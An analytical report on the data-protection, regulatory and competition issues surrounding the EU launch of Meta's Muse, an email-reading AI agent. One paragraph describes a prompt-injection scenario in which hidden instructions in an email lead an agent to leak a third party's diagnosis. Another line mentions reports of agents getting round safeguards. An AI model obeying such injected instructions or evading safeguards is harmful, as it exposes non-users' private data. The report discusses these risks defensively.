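Regulators have published little that fits this situation exactly. In February 2026, Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a 71-page guide to AI agents. Pliauškaitė noted in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that no other European authority had published anything as detailed on the subject. But the guide is for organisations that use agents in their work, and it covers neither household use nor the development of language models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has addressed AI training twice, in an opinion of December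 2024 and in draft guidelines of July 2026, but neither is about private mailboxes. Much of Bruno's position therefore has to be worked out from general rules.

### Reading the email to do a task

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for a controller and follows its instructions. Anna appears to be the controller because she connected the mailbox and asked for the hotel. However, she has no GDPR duties to Bruno over his email, because Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activities, such as planning a weekend with friends.

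This household exemption protects Anna but not Meta. Under Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, companies that provide the means for such activities remain subject to the law. Whether Meta is a controller or a processor is less clear. In the AEPD's analysis, a company that supplies an agent to a controller is normally a processor. When the customer is a business, that business owes the controller's duties. But Anna is exempt, so if Meta were only her processor, nobody would owe those duties to Bruno. Meta also makes many of the decisions, such as which model reads the email and what Muse remembers by default, so it is most likely a controller for at least those choices.

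Meta then needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, of which three are relevant:

- **Consent**, which a person can give only for their own data.
- **Contract**, which covers what is necessary to perform a contract with the person whose data it is.
- **Legitimate interests**, which covers what is necessary for a lawful and real interest, unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh it.

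Meta can rely on its contract with Anna to process her data, because Muse cannot plan the trip without reading her mail. Bruno has no contract with Meta and hasn't consented, and Anna can't consent for him. That leaves legitimate interests as the basis for processing his data, and these can include Anna's interest in getting her trip organised. People who send an email know that the recipient's software will open, filter and search it, and reading it once for a task the recipient has requested goes only a little further. Meta could probably justify this step under Article 6.

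The use of information about Bruno's illness is harder to justify because Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies, and neither contract nor legitimate interests is an exception. Explicit consent is, but it would have to come from Bruno. There is also an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but Bruno mentioned his illness in a private message to one friend.

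The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this rule broadly. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, a Swedish church worker had written on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court treated that as health data, so Bruno's remark about his multiple sclerosis certainly qualifies. Almost every mailbox contains some sensitive data. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

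On a strict interpretation, Muse may not open Anna's mailbox at all. The same interpretation would also create legal problems for spam filters and email search, which companies have run on other people's messages for decades. One alternative is to treat Anna as the person reading the mail, with Muse as her tool, so that Meta is responsible only for the choices it makes itself. Another comes from GC and Others, a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Neither argument is certain to hold for an AI agent, but regulators would have to accept something similar if people are to use software on their own mail.

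Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive also protects private messages. It requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the consent of "the users concerned". Since December 2020 this rule has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. The plural "users" includes Bruno as well as Anna. Lawyers can dispute whether the protection continues after an email has arrived, and whether an agent acting for Anna counts as someone other than a user.

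In 2017, when the EU was planning to replace the directive, the EDPB's predecessor asked for an explicit exception for services that people request for their own use, such as translation and virtual assistants. Only the person requesting the service would have had to consent. Regulators therefore thought it reasonable for an assistant to read one person's mail on that person's behalf, but they also thought it needed a rule allowing it. The EU never adopted that rule, because the Commission abandoned the replacement in 2025.

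The DPC cannot settle this question for the whole EU, because the GDPR's system of lead supervisory authorities does not cover the ePrivacy Directive. Each country enforces its own law implementing the directive. France, for example, fined Google €100 million over cookies in 2020 without going through the DPC.

### Remembering it

Muse might now save a note that Bruno has multiple sclerosis and needs a room without stairs, which would be useful the next time Anna plans something. The note would turn one sentence among thousands of messages into a fact about a named person that the agent can apply to any later task. Article 5 requires companies to use data only for the purpose they collected it for and to keep it no longer than necessary, so the justification for reading the email does not automatically extend to the note.

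If Anna tells Muse to remember Bruno's needs, the note resembles an entry in her address book, and the household exemption is at its strongest. If Muse makes the note on its own, a system Meta designed has chosen what to record, so Meta can less easily present itself as the maker of a neutral tool. Legitimate interests is still the only plausible legal basis for processing Bruno's data, but it weakens once the trip is over. The search-engine argument also weakens, because the agent picked out the illness for its usefulness. If Meta linked the note to Bruno's Facebook account, the DMA's rule on combining data could also apply.

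The AEPD warns that an agent's memory and logs may contain data about people who should not be in them. It recommends strict retention periods, separate memories for different purposes, and filters on what goes in. In this example, Muse could delete the note when the group checks out of the hotel, unless Anna asks it not to.

Under Article 14, a controller that gets someone's data from another source must tell that person, generally within a month. If this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the controller must publish the information instead. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) gives two examples of how this exception might apply. In one, a developer collects forum posts going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers, and need not contact the people who wrote them. In the other, a developer collects recent discussions among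 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, and must inform each person.

Muse has Bruno's email address, so his situation is closer to that of the 5,000. But notifying Bruno that an agent had stored his data would intrude on Anna's privacy, because it would reveal that she uses Muse and perhaps what she had asked it to do. A public notice is a more likely solution, though Bruno has little reason to read the privacy policy of an app he doesn't use.

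Bruno may also ask Meta for a copy of his data under Article 15 or for its deletion under Article 17. To answer, Meta would have to search Anna's virtual machine for his name, which it couldn't do with the Muse Confidential VM it promised in September. Article 11 partly allows for this, since a company need not collect extra data just to identify the people in its records. But the encryption that would keep Meta's staff from reading Bruno's email would also keep them from deleting it, so he would have to ask Anna to do it.

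### Passing details to another service

Article 5 requires Muse to share no more personal data than a task needs, a principle known as data minimisation. For example, Muse could ask a hotel for a room that someone can reach without stairs, instead of saying that a guest called Bruno has multiple sclerosis. If the booking is in Anna's name, the request gives the hotel nothing about Bruno's health that it can connect to him. In a similar example from the AEPD, an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event can ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading everybody's names.

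The hotel decides for itself how to use its guests' data, so it becomes a separate controller. A translation service that Muse used to read the hotel's reply would more likely be a processor. The hotel can rely on contract to process Anna's booking and on legitimate interests to process the other guests' names. If the hotel needed to know about Bruno's illness, the safe course would be to get his explicit consent. Anna is in touch with him, so Muse could prompt her to ask him before it sends anything.

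Sending data out also creates a security risk. The AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard called the Rule of 2, which engineers adapted from browser security. Under this rule, an agent that reads content from untrusted sources, has access to sensitive information, and acts automatically should have human supervision or an equivalent guarantee. The AEPD advises against, for example, an agent that answers email by itself. An attacker could send Anna a message with hidden instructions and receive Bruno's diagnosis in reply.

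The AEPD cites Meta's AI blog as one of its sources for the rule. Muse does all three things, so it depends on the Sentinel and Anna's approval to stay within the rule. Her approval protects Bruno only if she can see the text Muse is about to send, not just that it will contact a hotel.

Choosing a hotel is unlikely to fall under Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. In the AEPD's guide, such effects include lasting ones and, in extreme cases, exclusion or discrimination. If Anna were letting a flat and Muse rejected Bruno's application because of something in his email, Article 22 could well apply. Anna would probably also lose the household exemption, because letting a flat is a business activity.

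### Using it for model training

Meta alone would decide whether to train its models on Anna's interactions with Muse, including text from Bruno's email, so it would clearly be the controller. The household exemption helps with the other steps but not with training, because the purpose would be Meta's rather than Anna's.

Meta cannot rely on its contract with Anna as the legal basis for training, even on her own data, because Muse can book her hotel without training on her mail. In 2019 guidelines, the EDPB advised that improving a service is not usually necessary to provide it. Meta could ask Anna for consent, but she could give it only for her own data. Meta would again have to rely on legitimate interests for Bruno's data.

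The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested, left that possibility open. Under the opinion, developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but the company must also show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. The opinion did not cover special category data, such as information about Bruno's illness.

To show necessity, Meta would have to explain why less intrusive data would not work as well. The EDPB mentions synthetic data, which is artificially generated, and pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Meta could reasonably answer that real mailboxes are messier than invented ones, and that an agent trained on tidy examples will make mistakes with real mail. It could also pay volunteers for their mail, but the volunteers' correspondents would raise the same problem as Bruno.

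The argument for training looks weakest when Meta's interests are balanced against Bruno's. In the EDPB's draft, private data weighs more heavily against the company, and people are more likely to expect the reuse of something they have made visible to everyone. The draft suggests leaving out even social media posts that readers can see only after logging in. In its example of a developer that would generally pass the balancing test, the developer adds safeguards against the model repeating its training material and uses only freely accessible material that people manifestly made public, which excludes Bruno's email.

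These guidelines cover web scraping and expressly exclude a company's own data. They were still a draft, open for comments until 30 October 2026. But it is hard to see why a private email should get less protection than a post behind a login. The Cologne ruling that let Meta train on Europeans' posts in 2025 is little help here, because it concerned content that users had made public.

Article 9 is even harder to satisfy. The EDPB would let developers use the search-engine argument only if their activity resembles a search engine's, any special category data is incidental, they cannot reliably tell in advance whether such data is present, and they take measures to stop it from spreading. Training on private mail doesn't resemble indexing the public web, and Meta would know beforehand that millions of mailboxes contain health information. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission took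 the firm view that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. The rules support that view, although it is a regulator's statement and not a court judgment.

Training is also the hardest step to undo. Anna can disconnect her mailbox, Muse can delete its note, and the hotel can erase the booking. A model has no entry for Bruno that Meta could remove, and the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Even if Meta could show this, it would still have needed a legal basis for the training.

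Article 21 gives Bruno a right to object, for reasons relating to his situation, to processing that relies on legitimate interests. If he objected, Meta would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. The right is little use to someone who doesn't know about the processing, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model. Regulators can go further and order a company to delete an unlawful dataset and, in a serious case, the model trained on it. A business that uses someone else's model without checking whether the developer trained it lawfully may itself face enforcement, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026).

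Anna's opt-out from training doesn't settle any of this for Bruno, because it applies to her account and he has no say in whether she makes that choice. He also writes to other people. If 3% of them connected their mailboxes to Muse, and he corresponded with 50 people chosen at random, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of the 50 was connected. Bruno would need every connected correspondent to opt out.

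Excluding emails from training would help Bruno more, but Meta might still train on Anna's instructions to the agent. If she typed, "Find a hotel without stairs, because Bruno has multiple sclerosis," his illness would end up in the dataset unless a filter removed it.

### What the digital omnibus has changed

An EU reform under discussion would make AI training easier to justify, but it was not yet law when Muse arrived. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The part of the omnibus that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal in December, so the omnibus had not changed the GDPR rules that apply to Anna and Bruno.

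Member states changed their position on the main proposal for AI during the year. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed a new GDPR article on legitimate interests and AI training. In October the Council, which represents the member states' governments, included such an article in its negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

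Under the Council's Article 88bis, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, a company could rely on legitimate interests, without consent, to develop and operate AI. It would have to provide safeguards and let people object, whatever legal basis it used. The training data could include special category data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and prevent it from reaching third parties.

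Critics think this would give companies almost unlimited permission. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in the group's *AI* (2026). According to noyb, companies would automatically have an overriding interest, even when they used the data of people who had never been their customers. Cornelißen instead expects the balancing test to remain, because it is part of the legal basis the new article refers to. On that reading, the article would mostly confirm what the EDPB already accepts, but Bruno would lose his best argument under Article 6 if noyb is right.

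He would keep others. It is hard to describe health data as incidental when a company trains on private mailboxes. According to Cornelißen, the Council's changes to the ePrivacy Directive concern the separate rule on cookies and do not affect the confidentiality of messages.

The text could still change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The Council cannot begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. On 7 December, the day Muse reached the EU, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a dispute within the EPP, its largest political group. Meta evidently did not wait for the reform to pass before releasing Muse in the EU.

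### No licence to launch

A launch doesn't normally need the DPC's approval, so the company must decide whether its product complies and be able to prove it later. For risky products, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 before it starts processing data. The assessment must describe the planned processing, the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. The AEPD cautions that using an agent doesn't always make an assessment compulsory. Muse almost certainly needed one, since it is a new technology that handles special category data on a large scale.

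If high risks remain and the company has to consult the regulator, Article 36 gives the regulator eight weeks to provide written advice, plus six more in complex cases. The regulator can pause these periods while it waits for information. A full consultation could therefore take 98 days or longer, compared with the 90 days that the EU waited for Muse. But in its December statement the DPC mentioned only "engaging" with companies, not a consultation under Article 36, so the similar length doesn't show that one took place.

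Most contact before a launch is less formal. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI products as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. Companies show the DPC their plans, and it tries to influence the design before they begin using people's data. A company can decline to take part or reject the advice, but it then launches knowing the regulator may object.

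Two earlier cases show the choice between postponing and going ahead. In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it was about to launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU. The DPC said it had not yet seen an impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch until July. In 2024 the social network X trained its Grok model on European users' public posts. That August the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop it, and X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected.

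The possible penalties give companies a strong reason to choose Google's course. The maximum fine of 4% of turnover would be about $8 billion for Meta, which had revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025. The maximum for failing to carry out an assessment or to consult is 2%. An order to stop using certain data might be worse than either fine, because a company could have to switch off the main function of a mail-reading agent after millions of people had connected their accounts. Meta would have taken that risk if it had launched Muse in the EU in September.

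## What did the Irish and British data-protection regulators do before the launches?

Ireland's DPC and Britain's ICO dealt with makers of AI agents in the weeks before Muse launched in their territories. The ICO described an arrangement with Meta. The DPC announced concessions from several companies but named none of them, so its role in Muse's EU launch can only be inferred.

### How the DPC deals with a product before release

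Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its report on supervising AI on 25 September 2026, 17 days after Muse opened in the United States. The report covers 2021 to 2025, so it shows how the DPC usually works rather than how it handled Muse. The DPC calls its method a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop a product under a regulator's supervision before its public release. The Irish version is looser because it does not end with a licence.

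Over those five years the Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with about 180 AI products and services, an average of three a month, and the workload grew as generative AI spread. It named eleven of the companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The products included facial recognition, language models and agents, so neither Meta nor this kind of product was new to the DPC in the autumn of 2026.

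A company that takes part sends the DPC briefings, risk assessments, descriptions of its technical and organisational safeguards, and other compliance documents. For an agent like Muse, these would presumably explain what happens to an email after the agent opens it, what the agent remembers, and how the Sentinel stops data from leaving the virtual machine. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must also justify that choice. For Muse, the justification would have to cover non-users like Bruno, whose email was in Anna's mailbox.

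The DPC made recommendations in most of these cases. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reported that 72% of the supervision staff's "decisions" involved transparency, meaning what companies tell people about how their data is used. The figure most likely describes recommendations, because supervision normally ends in recommendations, while formal decisions come out of inquiries. The DPC also reported improvements in companies' legal grounds for using data, in how much data they used, and in their protection of children. It said its two main concerns were transparency and the use of legitimate interests as a basis for AI training.

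The DPC was generally strict about telling people how their data is used, even though some companies thought they had good reasons to say little. A bank's fraud detector, for example, works less well once fraudsters know how it works. As Woollacott reported, the DPC told companies that they must inform people before using their data and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so. It also warned against notices that are hard to find or that describe features a person doesn't use. The duty to inform people first is awkward for an agent that reads mail, because if Bruno emails Anna, he never sees the notice that Meta shows her when she connects her mailbox.

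A company that rejects a recommendation can no longer claim it was unaware of the problem, and regulators consider intent and negligence when they set a GDPR fine. The DPC can also use its formal powers. When it announced the report, it stressed that it was ready to intervene urgently if a company had not dealt with the risks properly.

The High Court is the fastest route, and in the Grok case X suspended its use of the disputed posts within days. An inquiry takes far longer. In September 2021 the DPC opened one into TikTok's transfers of data to China, and it announced the result, a €530 million fine, in May 2025. Supervision is attractive partly because an inquiry is too slow to change a product before millions of people use it.

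Meta has delayed an EU launch before after involving the DPC late. On 3 February 2020, the company, then called Facebook, told the regulator that it would launch its dating service in the EU ten days later. The DPC complained that it had not heard of the plan before and had received no impact assessment, and it sent officers to Facebook's Dublin office to collect the documents. Facebook replied that it had no legal duty to announce launches in advance. The DPC never prohibited the service, but Facebook postponed it and released it in Europe that October, eight months late.

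### The statement of 4 December

Three days before Muse opened in the EU, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The DPC said it had been in contact for several weeks with "a number of global technology companies" about agents, similar personalised tools and the training of the models behind them, and had told the companies of "critical" data-protection concerns.

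The DPC's first concern was the access that people give an agent when they connect their email or direct messages, which it considered "unprecedented" in scale. It was also worried about the people who exchange messages with these users, who are unlikely to know that an agent is involved or that it may use their data.

Several of the companies had also planned to train their models on data from private messages. The DPC told them that such training seriously intrudes on the private lives of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. After what the DPC called extensive engagement, those companies committed not to do it.

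The results varied with the kind of data and what the companies wanted to do with it:

| Use of data | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|
| Training on private communications | Every company that had planned it agreed to drop it |
| Training on special category data | Several companies agreed not to; talks continued |
| Training on other personal data | People could opt out |
| Other effects of using an agent | The DPC was still assessing them |

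The commitments on private messages were the firmest. The DPC told companies that they could train on special category data only "in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves room for a company that gets explicit consent. The wording also suggests that at least one company had not promised to exclude this data, though the DPC may just have been describing talks that were nearly finished.

The statement covers only training. The DPC did not rule on whether an agent may read Bruno's email to book a hotel, save a note about his illness, or pass it to someone else. It mentioned these uses only in general terms, as other issues it would assess with regulators elsewhere in the EU and EEA. So the launch of an agent three days later does not mean the DPC had accepted everything the agent did.

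It is also unclear what counts as a private communication. Email and direct messages clearly do, and the DPC gave them as examples. But if Anna asks Muse how to answer Bruno's email and quotes half of it, the quotation might count as a private communication or as part of her own conversation with Muse. Companies could interpret the commitment differently in such cases, and the DPC did not publish the text they had agreed to.

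Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* described the agreement as covering training in Europe. If so, it leaves out a lot of the mail Europeans send to people elsewhere. When an EU resident writes to a friend in Chicago who uses Muse, the American terms apply to the friend's account, and the DPC would have trouble regulating the use of that message.

This kind of commitment is weaker than an order, because breaking a promise to a regulator does not in itself breach the GDPR. The DPC would still have to show that the training broke the law. But it has already told the companies that the training does so, and a company that broke its commitment could hardly claim to have misunderstood. The DPC said it would make sure the companies kept their commitments and would take further action if necessary.

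### Was Meta one of the companies?

The DPC almost certainly talked to Meta. It supervises the company, which was days from offering EU residents an agent that connects to their mailboxes. The DPC is unlikely to have spent weeks discussing such agents with large technology companies and left Meta out.

It is less certain that Meta was one of the companies that planned to train on private messages and then dropped the plan. Neither Meta nor any journalist is known to have said so, and the link is an inference. The best evidence for it is that in the United States Meta trains by default on people's "interactions" with Muse, a term it left undefined. The DPC used similar language when it described plans to use data from message services "through interactions with an agent", so at several companies the word did cover people's mail. That makes the broad reading of Meta's terms more plausible,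 but other companies the DPC supervises also make assistants that work with email, and its statement could be entirely about a few of them.

The press did name one company, X, in a closely related case. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a Politico report, reported that X had trained its models on material about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

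X had already used the data, whereas the DPC's December statement describes companies that were still planning to. According to reports, the DPC asked X to stop training on the data but did not ask it to withdraw the agent. A company can run an agent without training on what the agent reads, so an objection to training need not delay a launch. Meta could in principle have offered Muse in the EU in September with training switched off and argued about training later.

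The dispute might have caused a delay anyway. A conversation with Muse mixes the user's words with text from emails and the agent's own replies. To leave the emails out of training, Meta would have to mark where each piece of text came from and keep track of it when Muse summarised or quoted a message. It would also have to rewrite its notices for users. Meta may also have preferred to see whether the DPC would accept its plans before giving them up.

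The DPC's statement probably wasn't what allowed Meta to launch Muse. The Commission confirmed on 30 November that Muse was coming, four days before the DPC published anything, and Meta had to prepare the app, its terms and its translations well before 7 December. If Meta made commitments to the DPC, it probably did so in November or earlier, and the DPC may have timed its statement to make them public before the launch.

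### What the ICO did before Muse opened in Britain

The ICO had been working on agents in public for longer. On 8 October it announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handled personal data or had promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Meta was among the ten, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). The companies agreed to explain more clearly how they train models on personal data and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. The ICO planned to check that they did, and accepted that some problems remained, including how to remove a person's details from a model after training.

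These changes concerned AI models in general, but on the same day the ICO also asked businesses and others for evidence on how agents use personal data. It had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, told the industry that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

The ICO then joined the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to explain how existing law applies to personal agents. The four British regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) on 30 October through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The paper mattered for Meta because Muse handles messages and spends money, so a single task could involve three or four of these regulators.

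On 16 November, eight days before Muse opened in Britain, the same four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expected of companies that release personal agents (DRCF, 2026). They said some companies had come to them early, but engagement had "not been consistently early or open". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quoted this as a warning to companies that had launched agents or were about to. The regulators named no company in this complaint. Meta was the obvious candidate to readers that week because its launch was due within days, but it could equally have been one of the companies that came early.

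When Muse opened on 24 November, Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, confirmed that the regulator had spoken to Meta before the launch. The ICO had been clear about Meta's legal duties, especially the need for "users and the wider public" to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people who have never opened the app, and the ICO did not explain how they could control the use of their data.

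Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology, users' experience of it and their feedback as Muse develops. This suits Muse, which changed every few weeks that autumn, because an assessment made before the launch would soon be out of date. Arnold did not say how often or for how long Meta would report, or whether any of the reports would be public. Meta could presumably leave the scheme, but it would gain little by doing so because the ICO can legally compel a company to hand over information.

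The ICO set out its expectations for consumer agents in November as well. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) summarised them on launch day:

- Developers should build privacy into an agent's design and its default settings.
- Users need meaningful controls, and the ICO will act against companies that rush to market without them.
- Detailed guidance will follow in spring 2027.

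The ICO's request for evidence closed on 20 November, four days before Muse opened, which left it little time to study the answers. Meta launched under an existing law and a set of initial expectations, while guidance on how that law applies to agents was still months away. This is normal for new technology, and a regulator that made companies wait for guidance would be running a licensing system that Parliament never created. The monitoring scheme probably substitutes for some of the missing guidance.

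The ICO and the CMA also advised the public to start with the agent's most limited mode, check what each connection lets it see, and look at what it has stored in its memory. They asked people to think carefully before giving it access to information about friends, family and colleagues. This is sensible advice for Anna, but Bruno's privacy still depends on how careful she is.

KBY Technologies also reported that the BBC's technology editor tried Muse for a week and found its requests for permission before every action reassuring but annoying. Looser settings reduced the number of requests. This is one person's experience, but it fits the approval fatigue that Meta's executives had described, which weakens any control users formally have.

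Arnold said that Meta was responsible for Muse's compliance with British privacy law. He did not confirm that Muse met the standard or suggest that it broke any rule. Some coverage overstated the ICO's role, including TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, which said that the ICO and the CMA had worked with Meta to ensure that Muse complied.

Less information about training is public in Britain than in Ireland. Meta told British users that they could switch off the use of their interactions for training, which suggests that it was on by default. The ICO announced no commitment about private messages. It may have obtained one without publishing it, or Meta may have used the same filters in both places. Going by what the regulators published, the DPC got more from companies on training, and the ICO got more from Meta on what would happen after the launch.

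### What the 13-day gap can show

The 13-day gap between the British and EU launches is a poor measure of how much data-protection law mattered, because Britain's law is so close to the GDPR that the rules they share could have delayed both launches equally. If Meta had needed ten weeks to meet those rules, both launches would have been ten weeks late and still 13 days apart. If meeting them had taken no time, Meta could have produced the same gap by planning one launch for late November and the other for early December.

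On the data-protection side, the differences that could explain the gap include the regulators themselves. The DPC had objected to training on private messages and was still discussing special category data, while the ICO was willing to let part of its scrutiny continue after the launch. Differences in the wording of the law probably mattered less. Parliament loosened the British rules on automated decisions in 2025, but those rules aren't about decisions like booking a hotel.

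The 13-day gap between the British and EU launches isn't a reliable measure, or even an upper limit, of how much longer the DPC delayed Muse than the ICO did, because Britain had delays of its own. Radar Digital reported that Meta revised Muse's British terms in talks with the CMA. If those talks held up the British launch by a month, Muse might otherwise have opened there in October, six weeks before it opened in the EU. The gap would also be misleading if Meta was ready in the EU earlier and waited so that it could launch in Britain first.

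The short gap between the launches suggests that Meta was preparing them at the same time, with similar documents for both regulators. If the ICO had accepted Muse with little scrutiny while the DPC held it up for months after it was otherwise ready, something else would have had to delay the British launch by nearly as long. The CMA's talks might have done so, but that would be quite a coincidence. The DPC's "recent weeks" of talks also fit simultaneous preparation, since they must have overlapped with the ICO's.

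### Criticism and replies

No privacy group is known to have responded publicly in the first days to the DPC's statement or to Muse's arrival in the EU. TechRadar reported widespread criticism of how much data Muse can access, but not of how the regulators had dealt with it. European campaigners were mostly busy with the digital omnibus. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (September 2026), Max Schrems of noyb warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

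Earlier disputes suggest what the groups would object to. In May 2025, when Meta was about to train on Europeans' public posts, noyb formally demanded that it stop, arguing that the law required people's consent in advance. Meta replied that noyb was wrong about the facts and the law, and that people had a clear way to object. The DPC's December statement does not resolve this disagreement. It excludes private messages from training, but for other personal data it reminds people of their right to opt out, which noyb has never accepted as sufficient.

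Campaigners have also questioned whether the DPC is independent enough to supervise Meta through private talks. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the DPC's three commissioners. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission. The government said Sweeney had been chosen through an independent process, and the Commission replied that it had no power over national appointments. Nothing suggests that the appointment affected Muse. Three days before the company's launch, the DPC called training on private messages unlawful, which a regulator that wanted to favour Meta would be unlikely to do.

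The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Outsiders cannot see what Meta submitted, which of the DPC's recommendations it accepted, or what any company promised. A formal decision would have to give reasons, and the company could challenge it in court. Other European regulators could also object, as they did in a case about Meta's personalised advertising that noyb started in 2018. The DPC's draft decision accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled the DPC, and in January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €390 million. Voluntary supervision gives other regulators no vote, so a mistake by the DPC is harder to correct.

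The DPC argues that early contact works best for everyone. It points to improvements that companies made before releasing their products, and says that strict data protection and innovation can go together. The advertising case supports early contact over a later fine, because it took more than four years and Meta kept using the data throughout. On private messages, the DPC got what it wanted before training began, at least from the companies that had only planned to use them.

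Other EU regulators had not publicly criticised the DPC's handling of agents by the time Muse opened. If they think a matter is urgent, they can act alone and impose measures on their own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's regulator began such a procedure against Meta's training plans in May 2025 but dropped it within weeks because it did not think a separate German measure would settle a European disagreement. The DPC has promised to work with its counterparts on agents, which may make a repeat less likely.

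## Could competition law or the AI Act have held Muse back?

Competition law, the DMA and the AI Act each affected how Meta could offer Muse in the EU, but none of them prohibited it. The DMA is the most likely of the three to have delayed the launch, because it restricts how Muse may use data from Instagram and Facebook. None of them changed between September and December in a way that made the launch easier, and neither Meta nor the Commission publicly linked any of them to the delay.

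### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

Muse works inside WhatsApp. When Meta launched the agent in the United States, it was already in a dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp. Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions, and until late 2025 an AI company could use it to offer an assistant that people messaged like any other contact. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as examples of such assistants (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

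Meta changed WhatsApp's terms on 15 October 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026), the new terms banned companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could therefore keep its customer-service bot, but ChatGPT had to leave. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, after which Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

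A WhatsApp spokesperson quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called the complaints "baseless" and said that chatbots had strained systems WhatsApp had not designed for them.

Italy's competition authority acted first and imposed interim measures in December 2025. The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December. It initially left Italy out to avoid duplicating the Italian case, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. The Commission suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position in messaging to get ahead in AI assistants.

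In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta formal objections and warned that it might impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it let rival assistants back in for a fee. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to afford in practice. In April the Commission concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and it added Italy to its case. Meta then offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

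That did not satisfy the Commission either. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), such an order requires both conduct that at first sight breaks competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission rarely uses this power and had last used it in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

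If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it and also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $27 million a day.

### Meta's objections

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free while many European companies kept paying for it (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

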